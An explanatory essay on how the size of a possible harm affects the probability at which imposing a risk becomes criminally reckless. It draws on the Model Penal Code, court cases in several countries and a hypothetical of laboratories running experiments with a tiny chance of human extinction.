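# How the magnitude of harm lowers the probability at which imposing a risk becomes reckless

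## What recklessness means and how the size of a harm enters it

Recklessness is the criminal law's term for knowingly taking a serious risk with other people's safety without a good enough reason. It lies between deliberate wrongdoing and carelessness. A reckless person does not intend the harm, and may hope it never happens, but knows of the danger and goes ahead anyway. Any risk imposition, meaning any act that exposes other people to a chance of harm, could in principle be reckless, though most are innocent. To distinguish reckless acts from innocent ones, courts and legal theorists usually look at how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Many hold that severity can make up for a low probability, so that a small chance of a terrible outcome can be reckless even if the same chance of a slight one would not be. The hardest case for this view is an act with a tiny chance of killing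 everyone.

### Four grades of fault

Most modern American definitions of recklessness descend from the Model Penal Code, a model statute published in 1962 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The Code has force only where a legislature adopts it, and states have edited it freely. The older common law sorted most crimes into those of "general intent" and those of "specific intent", terms that critics have long found vague and confusing, according to *Default Culpability Requirements* (2020). The Code appealed because it replaced them with a short, orderly list of defined states of mind. *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022) describes this list as the part of the Code that has most influenced American criminal law. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Report No. 2* (2017), a draft of a new code for Washington, counts at least 24 state statutes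 that follow the Code's definitions of recklessness and negligence. The Australian Attorney-General's Department, in *5.4 Recklessness*, traces the recklessness rule in Australia's federal code to the Model Penal Code.

Section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, which UMKC School of Law reproduces, lists four grades of culpability: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. A person acts purposely when they want the result. In *Borden v. United States* (2021), a Supreme Court case available on FindLaw, Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of a man who drives straight at a neighbor he reviles, wanting to hit him. A person acts knowingly when they are practically certain of the result, whether or not they want it. Kagan's example is a getaway driver who sees a pedestrian in his path and plows ahead, though he would prefer a clear road.

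The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission used one example for the two lower grades, recklessness and negligence. A driver speeds through a red light, with a meaningful likelihood of hitting someone who is stepping into the crosswalk. The driving looks the same in both cases, but it is reckless if the driver is aware of that likelihood and negligent if the driver is unaware of it but should have noticed.

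When a statute does not specify the state of mind for a crime, section 2.02(3) of the Model Penal Code requires at least recklessness. For many crimes, recklessness therefore marks the line between conviction and acquittal, as Treiman observed in *Recklessness and the Model Penal Code* (1981). However, the law professor Kenneth Simons, in *Should the Model Penal Code's Mens Rea Provisions Be Amended?* (2003), cited a survey in which only eleven states followed the Code on this point, six used negligence instead, and many others had no default.

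### The parts of the definition

Under section 2.02(2)(c), a person acts recklessly if he or she "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" of causing a harmful result. Disregarding the risk must also be a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same position. A prosecutor must prove awareness of the risk, that the risk was both substantial and unjustifiable, and that disregarding it was a gross deviation.

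Recklessness requires that a person actually be aware of the risk. The Attorney-General's Department gives the example of a motorist who lights a cigarette while filling a car with gasoline and causes an explosion. The danger is obvious to anyone who thinks about it, but the motorist probably did not, and that is negligence at most. Although the Code's wording suggests a broader requirement, both Simons and the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission read it to require awareness only that the risk is substantial, not that it is unjustifiable. A sincere belief that a dangerous project is worth the danger is therefore no defense.

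It is unclear whether a person is reckless if they know that a risk exists but think it too small to matter, which is a problem when probabilities are very small. Simons imagined a speeding driver who is supremely confident of avoiding a collision, and found that courts disagree about such cases. An Arizona appeals court in 1997 declined to find recklessness in a youth who believed that he could ride a shopping cart on two wheels through a busy parking lot without hitting a car. A Texas court in 1981 upheld a verdict of reckless manslaughter after a "quick-draw" game with a loaded gun, and apparently considered it irrelevant whether the defendant had thought the danger minimal. Almost anyone who ran a risk of human extinction would, like the speeding driver, be confident of avoiding the harm.

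The Code sets no numerical threshold for a "substantial" risk. The Attorney-General's Department suspects that the drafters of the Australian version chose the word for its "irreducible indeterminacy of meaning". It is fairly certain that a risk can be substantial without the harm being more likely than not.

Whether a risk is unjustifiable depends on what the person was trying to achieve. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission pointed out that people often take risks knowingly in ordinary life, and its examples show two separate reasons they may not be liable. Opening an umbrella in a crowd could injure someone, but the risk is insubstantial. Open-heart surgery carries a substantial risk of death, but its purpose justifies that risk.

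The requirement of a gross deviation keeps everyday carelessness, which may lead to civil damages, out of the criminal courts. It is also the vaguest part of the definition. New Jersey's law revision commission, which drafted the state's test, conceded in a 1971 commentary quoted by New Jersey Courts that no wording of it "does not beg the question in the last analysis". The jury has to decide whether the conduct deserves condemnation. To help juries do this, the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission proposed three sets of factors. The first covers the risk, including its severity, its likelihood and how far the person was aware of it. The second covers the conduct, including any legitimate social interest behind it and the chance of advancing that interest. The third covers circumstances outside the person's control that made it harder to take proper care.

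The Code's definition of recklessness does not directly mention "severity", which is the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's word. The Code applies its fault requirements to each element of an offense separately. In reckless manslaughter the relevant element is the death of another person, which one death satisfies as fully as eight billion would. The size of the harm therefore has to be considered under a looser phrase, the "nature and degree" of the risk, or in deciding whether the risk was justified. By the commission's reading, five states (Delaware, Maine, Montana, Ohio and South Dakota) left the magnitude of the risk out of their versions of the definition.

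### Expected harm and the sliding scale

The simplest way to combine the likelihood and size of a harm is to multiply them, which gives the expected harm. Suppose someone carries a ladder through a friend's living room, with a 1 in 10 chance of breaking a $50 vase and a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruining a $5,000 painting. The expected harm is $5 in each case. Over a thousand such trips, the carrier would break about a hundred vases and ruin about one painting, and each kind of accident would cost about $5,000 in total. A careful person therefore has as much reason to worry about the painting as about the vase, even though the painting will almost certainly survive any given trip.

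The sliding scale is the legal rule that the probability needed for liability falls as the possible harm grows. Whether the Code contains this rule is disputable. Simons described two readings of the word "substantial." On the first, a risk must reach a fixed minimum probability, say 5 percent, whatever the harm. On the second, the minimum depends on the harm, so a 1 percent risk of death might be substantial while a lesser injury would require at least 10 percent. He found it unclear which reading the drafters intended. Some judges have since adopted the second, most explicitly in the Colorado Supreme Court's *People v. Hall* (2000), a case about a fatal skiing collision.

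This choice can decide whether imposing a small risk of extinction counts as reckless. Under a fixed minimum probability, a court could consider the size of the harm only when deciding whether a risk above the minimum was justified. It would find a 1 in 100 million chance of any harm, even human extinction, too unlikely to be reckless before considering how bad the harm would be.

The required probability can also depend on the person's reasons. A footnote in the Code's commentary, which Simons quotes, allows that smaller risks might suffice where there is "no pretense of any justification" for running them. In *United States v. Boyd* (2007), the Seventh Circuit reasoned similarly that the risk from gunfire near people, though not large as a probability, was substantial relative to how gratuitous the shooting was. The legal theorist Larry Alexander would go further and drop the word "substantial",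 so that knowingly imposing even a tiny risk could be reckless if the reasons were bad enough. Alexander also describes a sliding scale, but his threshold moves with the quality of the reason rather than the size of the harm. Both factors affect whether a risk is justified, because a reason that is good enough for a 1 percent chance of a broken arm may be nowhere near good enough for a 1 percent chance of a death.

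### Three claims that people run together

People who invoke the sliding scale may mean one of three things. The modest claim is that the probability required for recklessness falls as the harm grows. A stronger claim is that it falls in proportion, so a harm a thousand times worse requires only a thousandth of the probability. The third is that for any probability above zero, some harm would be bad enough to make imposing the risk reckless.

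A rule can satisfy the modest claim even if the probability it requires stops falling at some point. Strict proportion implies that there is no floor, at least if harms can grow without limit, but the required probability can also fall forever without falling in proportion to the harm. The table applies three rules to larger harms, starting each from Simons's illustrative figure of 1 percent for a single death. The middle rule cuts the required probability tenfold for every hundredfold increase in deaths. The last follows strict proportion down to 1 in 1 million and goes no lower.

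| Possible deaths | Strict proportion | Slower fall, no floor | Strict proportion with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion | about 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1 million |

The two rules differ by a factor of ten at most when a hundred deaths are at stake, but at eight billion deaths, strict proportion is about 90,000 times more demanding than the rule under which the threshold probability falls more slowly. Judges who decide ordinary cases about cars and guns never need to say which rule they are applying, so agreement in those cases with the modest claim that greater harm lowers the threshold is weak evidence for either of the bolder claims about how fast it falls.

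Strict proportion is appealing because it matches expected harm exactly. The Hand formula, a test from negligence law, has the same form, since it compares the burden of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. But strict proportion assumes that culpability depends only on expected harm. Simons doubted this in *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?* (2010). He thought that how an actor distributes and concentrates risks among people also matters, and that culpability might not vary smoothly with the numbers.

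The same essay is a review of *Crime and Culpability* (2009), in which Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan defend a version of the no-floor claim. They hold that imposing a risk, however small, is reckless whenever the actor's reasons fail to outweigh it. Simons illustrated an uncomfortable consequence with Franklin, who walks through a crowd solely because he hopes, sadistically, that someone will bump into him and get hurt. The risk is minuscule, but his reason is worthless, so on their view he is a criminal. Alexander and Ferzan themselves raise the troubling case of Deborah, who drives carefully but gets only the slightest enjoyment from it. Even careful driving endangers people, and they consider it a close question whether hers is justifiable.

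Simons answered that at this level of risk very little is needed to make an act innocent. Other people on the road would not object to Deborah's careful driving, and a small social benefit would justify it just as their consent would. But he did not conclude that the law needs a minimum level of risk. He agreed with Alexander and Ferzan that someone with an especially bad reason should not impose even a less than substantial risk. The Attorney-General's Department reports a similar view from an Australian textbook, which says that for conduct with no redeeming social value, any risk beyond a "bare logical possibility" may count as substantial.

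All of this support for the no-floor claim comes from cases in which people act for malicious or empty reasons. It does not cover someone who has a respectable purpose and imposes a tiny chance of an enormous harm. In that case, the size of the harm alone would have to lower the threshold for recklessness, despite the appeal of a de minimis threshold, a probability below which philosophers and regulators treat a risk as zero.

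### Twenty laboratories

Suppose twenty laboratories each plan one run of an experiment. Each run is worth $10 billion and has a 1 in 100 million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. Assume for now that these figures are right and that every director knows them. The expected harm of a single run is 8 billion deaths divided by 100 million, or 80 deaths. A project certain to kill 80 people would have the same expected harm, although the run would almost surely kill nobody.

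Each laboratory's director is aware of the risk but could deny that the laboratory is reckless by arguing, like the confident driver, that a 1 in 100 million chance is too small to be substantial. In the table, the risk from a single run is 8,000 times the limit under strict proportion but well within the limit under the other two rules. Those limits are calculated from a starting figure that Simons offered only as an illustration, and they leave out the $10 billion. They also assess each laboratory separately, without counting the other nineteen.

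A manslaughter conviction also requires a death, and this accident would leave no one alive to hold a trial. Some offenses avoid that problem because, as the Attorney-General's Department explains, they punish creating a danger whether or not harm follows. A prosecutor who relied on one would still have to persuade a court that a 1 in 100 million chance was a substantial risk.

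## How criminal courts read "substantial risk"

Whether a 1 in 100 million chance can be a substantial risk depends on what judges mean by "substantial", which they have rarely explained. The Colorado Supreme Court made the fullest American attempt in *People v. Hall* in April 2000, when it considered whether a skier could be reckless about causing a death even if his skiing was very unlikely to kill anyone.

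### The collision at Vail

On April 20, 1997, Nathan Hall finished his shift as a lift operator on Vail Mountain and skied down toward the base. He had raced in high school, where his coach taught him to ski under control. Witnesses saw him heading straight down a bumpy slope without turning, leaning back with his ski tips in the air and his arms out for balance. One of them, an expert skier, estimated that Hall was going about three times as fast as he was. Hall flew off a knoll, saw people below him and could not stop. He hit Allen Cobb, who was crossing the slope, hard enough to fracture the thickest part of Cobb's skull and kill him.

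Prosecutors charged Hall with reckless manslaughter, a felony. At a preliminary hearing in Colorado, a judge asks only whether the evidence would let a reasonable person believe the defendant committed the crime. The county court dismissed the charge even under that low standard, because it thought skiing too fast for the conditions was much less dangerous than the conduct in earlier manslaughter cases, such as firing a gun at someone or kicking an unconscious person in the head.

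The district court agreed, holding that a risk of death is substantial only if death is "at least more likely than not", and nobody would think that fast skiing has a fifty percent chance of killing someone. Under this test, hardly any accidental killing could be reckless, since even drunk drivers usually get home without killing anyone.

The Colorado Supreme Court reversed. The district court had taken its test from two older opinions in which the Supreme Court used the words "probability" and "likelihood". The Supreme Court explained that it had meant only some chance of the result, which could be well below fifty percent.

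### Likelihood and magnitude

The court replaced the fifty percent test, holding that whether a risk is substantial depends on both the likelihood and magnitude of the harm. It gave the example of a person who loads one bullet into a revolver, points it at someone's head and pulls the trigger. The chance of death is at most one in six, but the risk is substantial because a life is at stake. Conversely, a fairly high probability of a very minor harm is probably not a substantial risk.

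In support, the court quoted a footnote from *State v. Standiford*, a 1988 Utah Supreme Court murder case. The Utah judges had reasoned that because a risk of death is always serious, "only some likelihood that death will occur" might be enough for most people to call the risk substantial and unjustifiable.

Nobody in *Hall* estimated the chance that Hall would kill someone. A detective knew of two other fatal collisions between skiers on the mountain in eleven years, and the justices accepted that the risk of death was "probably slight". They still found enough evidence for a trial, because a court has to look at what the person actually did rather than the general type of activity. Driving a truck is ordinarily safe, but driving one with failing brakes on a highway may not be. Similarly, a reasonable person could conclude that Hall was skiing in the way that leads to the rare death, even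 though skiing is ordinarily safe. His only reason for skiing that way was his own enjoyment.

By this reasoning, a director at one of the twenty laboratories who knew of a specific danger in the planned run could not defend going ahead by pointing out that experiments in general rarely hurt anyone.

The decision settled only that Hall had to stand trial. In November 2000 a jury acquitted him of reckless manslaughter and convicted him of criminally negligent homicide. The Colorado Supreme Court had noted in a footnote that the same risk suffices for either crime, and that the crimes differ in whether the defendant was aware of it. The jurors presumably thought the risk was substantial but doubted that Hall had noticed it.

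*Hall* is good authority for the claim that a worse harm requires a smaller probability, but weak authority for any stronger claim. The lowest odds the court mentioned, one in six, are far higher than those of most accidents. According to the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission, courts in Washington list Russian roulette with another person among the textbook examples of murder by extreme recklessness, a graver crime than manslaughter. Because that risk can support a murder conviction, it is little guide to the smallest risk that could support a lesser one.

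Manslaughter always involves a death, so the court was comparing death with lesser injuries. It did not ask whether a risk of killing a hundred people could be substantial at a lower probability than a risk of killing one. The *Standiford* footnote gives no reason to treat risks differently according to how many people might die. If any risk of death is serious, then a risk of one death and a risk of a billion deaths are both serious.

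### A minimum probability or a single weighing

Under *Hall*, a prosecutor must show that a risk was substantial before anyone considers whether it was justified. The probability required for a risk to be substantial varies with the harm. Courts and scholars disagree about whether the law should require a minimum probability, and about whether that minimum should vary with the harm.

The case for a fixed minimum probability is that it would make recklessness resemble knowledge, the next grade up. A person who acts knowingly must be practically certain of the result, whatever it is. If recklessness works the same way, Simons explained, a single figure such as 5 percent would apply to every crime. To be reckless, a man who throws a punch would have to be aware of at least a 5 percent chance of injuring someone, and a shopkeeper who sells liquor would have to be aware of at least the same chance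 that the buyer is under age. The Model Penal Code's commentary gives this reading some support, since the drafters wrote of being aware that a risk is substantial but never of being aware that it is unjustifiable. That suggests they thought the defendant had to notice the size of the risk, while the jury would decide whether it was justified.

A minimum probability that seems sensible for selling beer is much too high when the risk is death. Simons imagined a man who drag-races in what he reasonably takes to be an abandoned parking lot, and another who fires a gun into the air to frighten someone. Each may be aware of only a tiny chance of killing anybody. Under a fixed 5 percent minimum, neither could be guilty of reckless manslaughter if someone died, even though neither had a good reason to take the risk.

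Alaska's courts have long used a single weighing instead. In *Neitzel v. State* (1982), which the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission quoted, an appeals court told jurors to consider four things together: the social usefulness of the conduct, the magnitude of the risk (both how bad the harm would be and how likely it is), the person's knowledge of the risk, and any precautions. A small probability of a terrible harm therefore does not have to pass a preliminary test before the jury weighs it against the benefits.

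The commission's own draft is a compromise. It dropped the word "unjustifiable", as at least seven states had done, because a jury already has to consider the justification when it decides whether conduct was a gross deviation from reasonable care. The jury also considers the severity of the harm at that stage. But the draft still requires the person to be aware of a substantial risk, which the commission paraphrased in its examples as awareness of a "meaningful likelihood" of harm. A laboratory director could reasonably say that 1 in 100 million is not a meaningful likelihood, and the jury might then never reach the stage where it would weigh the eight billion lives.

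The order of the questions could decide the case. A court that required a fixed minimum probability would acquit the director at once, while a court that used a single weighing would go straight to comparing the danger with the $10 billion. Under *Hall*, the outcome would depend on how far the required probability falls as the harm grows, which the Colorado justices had no reason to consider.

### Doing without a minimum

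Alexander and Ferzan would abolish the requirement that a risk be substantial. In "The Essence of Culpability", a chapter of *Crime and Culpability*, Alexander, Ferzan and Morse (2009) argued that whether a risk is substantial is not a separate question from whether it is justifiable. They would only compare the risks with the reasons for taking them. As Simons explained, a person whose act endangers several things at once, such as lives and property, must add those risks together.

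One of Alexander's examples, which Simons cites, shows why this is attractive. Someone builds a Russian roulette machine with an extremely low chance of firing and uses it on an unwilling victim. Few people would excuse the operator just because the machine was unlikely to fire, since the victim gains nothing and the operator has no decent reason to use it. The low probability seems to make the act less bad, but not innocent.

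But the theory also makes it criminal to impose minuscule risks, such as the one that Simons's Franklin, the sadist in the crowd, imposes on the people around him. Alexander and Ferzan also believe that culpability does not depend on whether harm occurs. Simons observed that these two positions together make Franklin a criminal even if he gets home without touching anyone. Simons attributed this objection to an "unfriendly critic" and did not think it refuted the theory.

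Alexander and Ferzan's best reply uses a similar character, Frankie, who drives carefully to the house of a person she intends to murder. They consider the drive reckless, apart from the murder, because she exposes everyone on the road to a small risk for a purpose with no social value. We would readily call Frankie reckless if she had instead walked there with a gun strapped to her back and it had misfired. Simons added that this would be true even if she thought the gun was no more dangerous than the car. Calling the drive reckless sounds absurd partly because driving is so familiar, and the low probability cannot be the whole explanation.

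Simons thought consent explained most of the rest, as it did for Deborah's careful driving. People who put up with careful drivers probably would not put up with a stranger carrying a gun that might go off. If Frankie chose to drive because she could drop a friend at a store on the way, even that small benefit would probably justify the trip. He compared Frankie with a man who buys his hated aunt a plane ticket in the hope that the plane will crash. If the man has no reason to think this plane is less safe than any other, the aunt might be happy to have the ticket.

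The gun example is a good argument against a fixed minimum probability, but like Franklin's stroll, it depends on a bad motive and not on an enormous harm. In the laboratory case, the theory removes the director's first defense, so everything depends on how 80 expected deaths compare with $10 billion. Simons complained that the theory's sample jury instruction gives jurors "absolutely no guidance" about which reasons justify creating a risk. This gap is serious when the stakes are this large and no jury has any experience with them.

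Simons also predicted that few scholars and even fewer legislators would accept the theory. Alexander and Ferzan have not retreated from it. In *A Reply to Our Critics* (2022), they described their later book on the subject as an attempt to reflect on their views rather than rethink them.

### Australia and England

Courts in the Australian state of Victoria changed their test much as Colorado's did. The Attorney-General's Department reports that they once required harm to be more likely than not, but dropped that requirement in 1993 in *Faure*, a case about Russian roulette. Australian law has remained unsettled since then. Some judges ask whether the harm was probable and others whether it was merely possible, and one textbook the department cites concluded that the meaning varies with the offense.

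The department says "substantial risk" is vague because the phrase has to cover offenses of very different seriousness. Under the federal code, recklessness about death is enough for murder, but recklessness is also the default requirement for the most trivial federal offenses. A sliding scale that required a lower probability for murder than for minor offenses would solve this problem, but the code does not contain one.

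The nearest Australian equivalent is the "bare logical possibility" standard from the textbook *Howard's Criminal Law*. The department notes that other authors are more cautious. The standard's scale also depends on the wrong variable for present purposes, because the required risk falls as the conduct becomes less socially acceptable rather than as the harm becomes worse. Twenty respected laboratories doing valuable research would be at the end of the scale where the required risk is highest.

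English law defines recklessness without the word "substantial". Under Lord Bingham's definition in *R v G* (2003), a person is reckless if they are aware of "a risk" that a result will occur and it is unreasonable to take that risk in the circumstances known to them. In that case, two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to some newspapers behind a shop and left, expecting the fire to burn itself out. It spread and caused about £1 million of damage. The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, quashed their arson convictions because nobody had shown that they were aware of the danger.

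The definition sets no minimum probability, so a prosecutor could argue that a known 1 in 100 million chance of extinction is "a risk" and that taking it is unreasonable. *R v G* gives this argument little support. The outcome depended on what two children had noticed, and the Lords did not need to decide how small a risk could be. Strictly, the definition also applied only to a statute about damage to property. English courts have since used it more widely, but juries must still do the difficult weighing needed to decide whether taking a risk was "unreasonable".

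### The gravity of a disease in Canada

The Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *R. v. Mabior* (2012) is the clearest statement from a country's highest court that severity lowers the required probability, though it is not strictly about recklessness. Prosecutors had charged a man with nine counts of aggravated sexual assault because he had not told nine sexual partners that he had HIV. None of them caught it. Under *R. v. Cuerrier* (1998), this kind of deception cancels a partner's consent only if the sex carries a "significant risk of serious bodily harm". The trial judge convicted him on six counts and acquitted him on the other three, reasoning that sex with a condom while the virus was undetectable in his blood did not create a significant risk.

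The Supreme Court of Canada read "significant risk" to mean a realistic possibility of transmitting HIV. Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin reasoned that the more serious the disease, the lower the chance of transmission that counts as significant. Since HIV is incurable and can be fatal if untreated, a small chance of passing it on was enough.

The Supreme Court of Canada required a realistic possibility of transmission, not just any chance. On the evidence before it, a low level of virus in the blood combined with condom use reduced the risk below that threshold. Either alone might not be enough. In *R. v. D.C.*, a companion case, the accused had no detectable virus, and the court held that a condom was still necessary. It upheld the acquittal only because the evidence that the couple had not used one was too weak.

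No one knows what probability a "realistic possibility" corresponds to. The legal blog post *Risks, numbers and criminal responsibility* (2012) jokingly describes the judges as having "playfully" left their readers to calculate it, and notes that courts prefer words to numbers.

*Mabior* supports the modest claim more directly than *Hall* does, but it can be read in two ways when the harm is much worse than HIV. A prosecutor would argue that the required probability should keep falling as the harm gets worse, because nothing in the chief justice's reasoning implies a minimum. A defendant would argue that "realistic" is a separate limit, and that a 1 in 100 million chance is unrealistic however severe the harm. The court did not have to choose between these readings because both give the same result for HIV.

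### "Likely" in American military law

Three years later an American military court considered similar facts and abandoned its sliding scale. David Gutierrez, an Air Force technical sergeant, did not tell his sexual partners that he had HIV. There was no evidence that he infected any of them. A court-martial convicted him of aggravated assault, which requires a means or force "likely to produce death or grievous bodily harm".

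At the time, military judges read "likely" very broadly in such cases. They followed *United States v. Joseph* (1993). As Art Leonard Observations' *Military Appeals Court Changes Analysis of Aggravate Assault HIV Exposure Cases* recounts, the court held in that case that the test was how likely the virus was to cause death or serious injury once in the victim's body, not the statistical probability of it getting there. The chance of infection only had to be more than fanciful, speculative or remote. In 1998 and 2008, the court said explicitly that a statistically low risk could be enough where the harm was great.

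Estimates from the government's own expert undid this rule. According to the U.S. Air Force Court of Criminal Appeals' *United States v. Gutierrez* (2014), the expert put the chance of transmission from unprotected vaginal intercourse at 1 to 10 in 10,000 at the low end, and 10 to 20 in 10,000 (at most 1 in 500) at the high end.

In February 2015, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces held in *United States v. Gutierrez* that a 1 in 500 chance was not "likely" in the plain English meaning of the word. The court reversed the conviction for aggravated assault, left a lesser one for assault consummated by a battery, and overruled *Joseph*. According to the Center for HIV Law and Policy's *United States v. Gutierrez* (2015), military courts had for more than twenty years applied one standard to HIV and another to every other alleged assault. That November, the court relied on *Gutierrez*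 to overturn a conviction for reckless endangerment as well (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, 2015).

A defendant in a case about a tiny risk of extinction would cite *Gutierrez*, but much of its force comes from the wording of the offense. "Likely" describes a probability, and the military statute covers the severity of the harm in a separate phrase, so the judges had little room to let greater severity make up for a lower probability. "Substantial" can describe the size of a danger as well as its probability, and the Colorado justices had refused to treat it as a synonym for "likely". *Gutierrez* is therefore better evidence that a legislature can exclude the sliding scale through its wording than that the scale is wrong.

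It may also show that an actual number can change how a court reads "substantial risk". Under *Joseph*, judges could say that a risk was more than fanciful without estimating it. That reading became hard to defend once the case centered on a figure of 1 in 500. The twenty directors' figure is 200,000 times smaller than that.

### Harms greater than one death

All these courts were dealing with harm to one person at a time, and their decisions settle little about larger harms. Suppose that a court took the odds in the revolver example as the minimum, and held that a risk of one death is substantial only at one in six or more. If the required probability fell in strict proportion to the number of deaths, the minimum for eight billion deaths would be 1 in 48 billion, and the risk from a single laboratory run would be 480 times that minimum. If the required probability fell only tenfold for each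 hundredfold increase in deaths, the minimum would be about 1 in 540,000, and the risk from the run would be far below it. With Simons's much stricter starting figure of 1 percent, the run would still exceed the minimum under the first rule and fall below it under the second.

The starting figure can still matter under the slower rule, where the run would exceed the limit if a court regarded a chance of about 1 in 1,100 of killing one person as substantial. That chance is close to the range in which the Canadian and American military judges disagreed, although they were considering infection, not certain death. Under strict proportion, the starting figure makes no difference, because the run would exceed the limit with any of these figures.

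A court might also ignore the number of deaths and ask only how likely it is that somebody will die. That question follows naturally from the Colorado Supreme Court's observation that the person at risk in a manslaughter case need not be a particular individual. For the laboratory run, the probability is 1 in 100 million. If a factory's fumes instead gave each of the eight billion people alive an independent 1 in 100 million chance of dying, each person would face the same risk and the expected number of deaths would again be 80. But somebody would almost certainly die, and any court would readily call that risk substantial. Judged this way, the laboratory run, which could end humanity, is less serious than the factory's fumes, because its victims would either all die or all survive.

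Robinson objected in *Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard or Inattentiveness* that criminal codes based on the Model Penal Code describe when a person's attitude to a risk deserves punishment but never define which risks the law prohibits. That definition has to come from decided cases, and prosecutors mostly bring cases in which the defendant had little justification for taking the risk. The Attorney-General's Department found no reported Australian case in which a defendant had defeated a charge of recklessness by showing that the risk was justified. No court has yet decided whether the required probability keeps falling when the possible deaths run to thousands or billions, how fast it falls, or whether it ever stops.

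## Deciding which probability counts and how far to trust it

The laboratory example has so far assumed that the 1 in 100 million figure is right and that every director knows it. In a real case, a director's belief about the danger might differ from what the evidence supported, and a court would have to decide whether to judge by the belief or the evidence. It would also have to decide how far to trust scientists' calculation of such a small probability.

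### Belief, evidence and chance

Yaffe, in *Intoxication, Recklessness and Negligence*, used a two-headed coin to show how subjective, evidential and physical probabilities can differ. A man who has no reason to doubt the coin in his pocket acts on the belief that it has a one in two chance of landing heads, which is his subjective probability. An evidential probability is the probability a body of evidence supports. If a friend had warned the man about the coin and he had not listened, his evidence would support a figure well above one half. The physical probability of heads is 1 whatever anyone believes, because the coin has no tails.

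Recklessness depends on what the person was aware of, so the subjective probability counts. For negligence, the evidential probability counts, because the test is what a reasonable person in the same position would have concluded.

The probability of harm that a person perceives can be very different from the probability that the evidence supports. Simons cited *People v. Strong* (1975), in which a man killed someone by putting three knives and a hatchet into their chest. He believed that he could stop a person's heartbeat and then stab them harmlessly. On any sensible view of the evidence, death was nearly certain, but the man may have thought there was no danger. New York's highest court held that the jury should have had the option of convicting him of negligent homicide instead of reckless manslaughter.

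Neither test uses the physical chance, which may be impossible to know. In the laboratory example, the laws of physics may rule out the disaster, or they may make it certain in a particular run. The 1 in 100 million may only describe how unsure scientists are about which laws are true. Alexander and Ferzan reasoned that with complete information any harm would have a probability of either 0 or 1, so they measure risk by the actor's beliefs alone.

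Their approach can convict people who endangered nobody. Robinson imagined a law professor who takes his children to a conference in Tel Aviv, wrongly believing that violence elsewhere in the region threatens the city. He thought most people would not want to punish the professor. Wisconsin's statute avoids this result by requiring that the person both create a substantial risk and be aware of it. In Wisconsin, a director who feared an experiment that the evidence showed to be harmless would have a defense.

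### Knowing that an act is dangerous without knowing how

If a risk can be substantial because of the size of the harm, a person who does not know how large the harm could be may not know that the risk is substantial. Suppose a director knows that an accident has a 1 in 100 million chance of happening but thinks it could kill at most ten people. Even if the threshold for a substantial risk started at 1 percent for one death and fell in strict proportion to the number of deaths, this risk as the director understands it would be too small to qualify. The director would have as good a defense as someone who knew that the accident could kill everyone but thought the accident was impossible.

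This assumes that the person must notice how serious the risk is, not just the facts that make it serious. Simons thought the law very likely requires this, because otherwise recklessness would be much closer to negligence. The person does not have to think in legal terms. A speeding driver has noticed enough if he sees a pedestrian, decides he can probably avoid hitting him, and thinks speeding is worth the risk anyway.

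Most people think less clearly than that driver. Someone who runs a red light usually knows that it is dangerous without thinking specifically about hitting a pedestrian. Ferzan's *Opaque Recklessness* (2001) gave that name to knowingly doing something risky without thinking through the specific harms. Some courts already treat such people as reckless. Simons described a Colorado case in which a drunk driver hit a car carrying children. The driver had not known that they were there, but the court upheld a finding of reckless child abuse because he had disregarded the risk that any car on the road might contain children. Simons worried that if general knowledge of danger were enough, many cases of negligence would become cases of recklessness, since nearly everyone knows that it is dangerous to drive while distracted by a phone call.

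Ferzan rejected two simple solutions. One was to treat a decision to risk some harm as a decision to risk death whenever death resulted, which she thought misrepresented what was in the person's mind. The other was to look for an earlier decision not to think about the risk. She doubted that people can make themselves unaware of a risk, and the earlier decision might be just as opaque. She instead proposed a new mental state that combines a conscious decision to do something dangerous with a preconscious appreciation of the exact risk, meaning that the person knows the risk but is not thinking about it at the time.

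Her proposal suits the red light, because every driver knows what can happen at a crossing, but it is less useful for an unfamiliar danger. A director who signs off on an experiment labeled "hazardous" cannot have a preconscious appreciation of a world-ending accident that nobody has described to them. If the safety team had explained the accident a month earlier, the director might well have one. A prosecutor would therefore need to find out who briefed the director and what they said.

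### The chance that the calculation is wrong

A director who did know about the danger would probably have learned the probability from a safety report. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argued that nobody should take such a figure at face value. Scientists who calculate a risk of 1 in 1 billion have shown only that this is the risk if their argument is sound. To find the overall risk, one must also consider the possibility that the argument is flawed:

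P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe and A means the argument is sound. The first term is the calculated risk multiplied by the chance that the argument is sound. The second is the risk if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed.

Suppose an argument puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 in 1 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Suppose also that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The case where the argument is sound adds 0.999 times 1 in 1 billion, or about 1 in 1 billion, to the overall risk. The case where it is flawed adds 1 in 1,000 times 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 1 million. The overall risk is therefore just over 1 in 1 million, about a thousand times the argument's estimate, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

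The correction matters much less for larger risks. If the calculated risk were 10 percent, adding 1 in 1 million would make no practical difference. Doubts about the argument could also lower a very high estimate. But when an estimate is close to zero, almost any other value would be higher, so these doubts nearly always raise it.

The table applies the formula to the laboratories, assuming their figure of 1 in 100 million came from a safety report. The second row shows the result if the scientists had calculated a risk 10,000 times smaller.

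| Calculated risk | Chance the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 990,000 |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |
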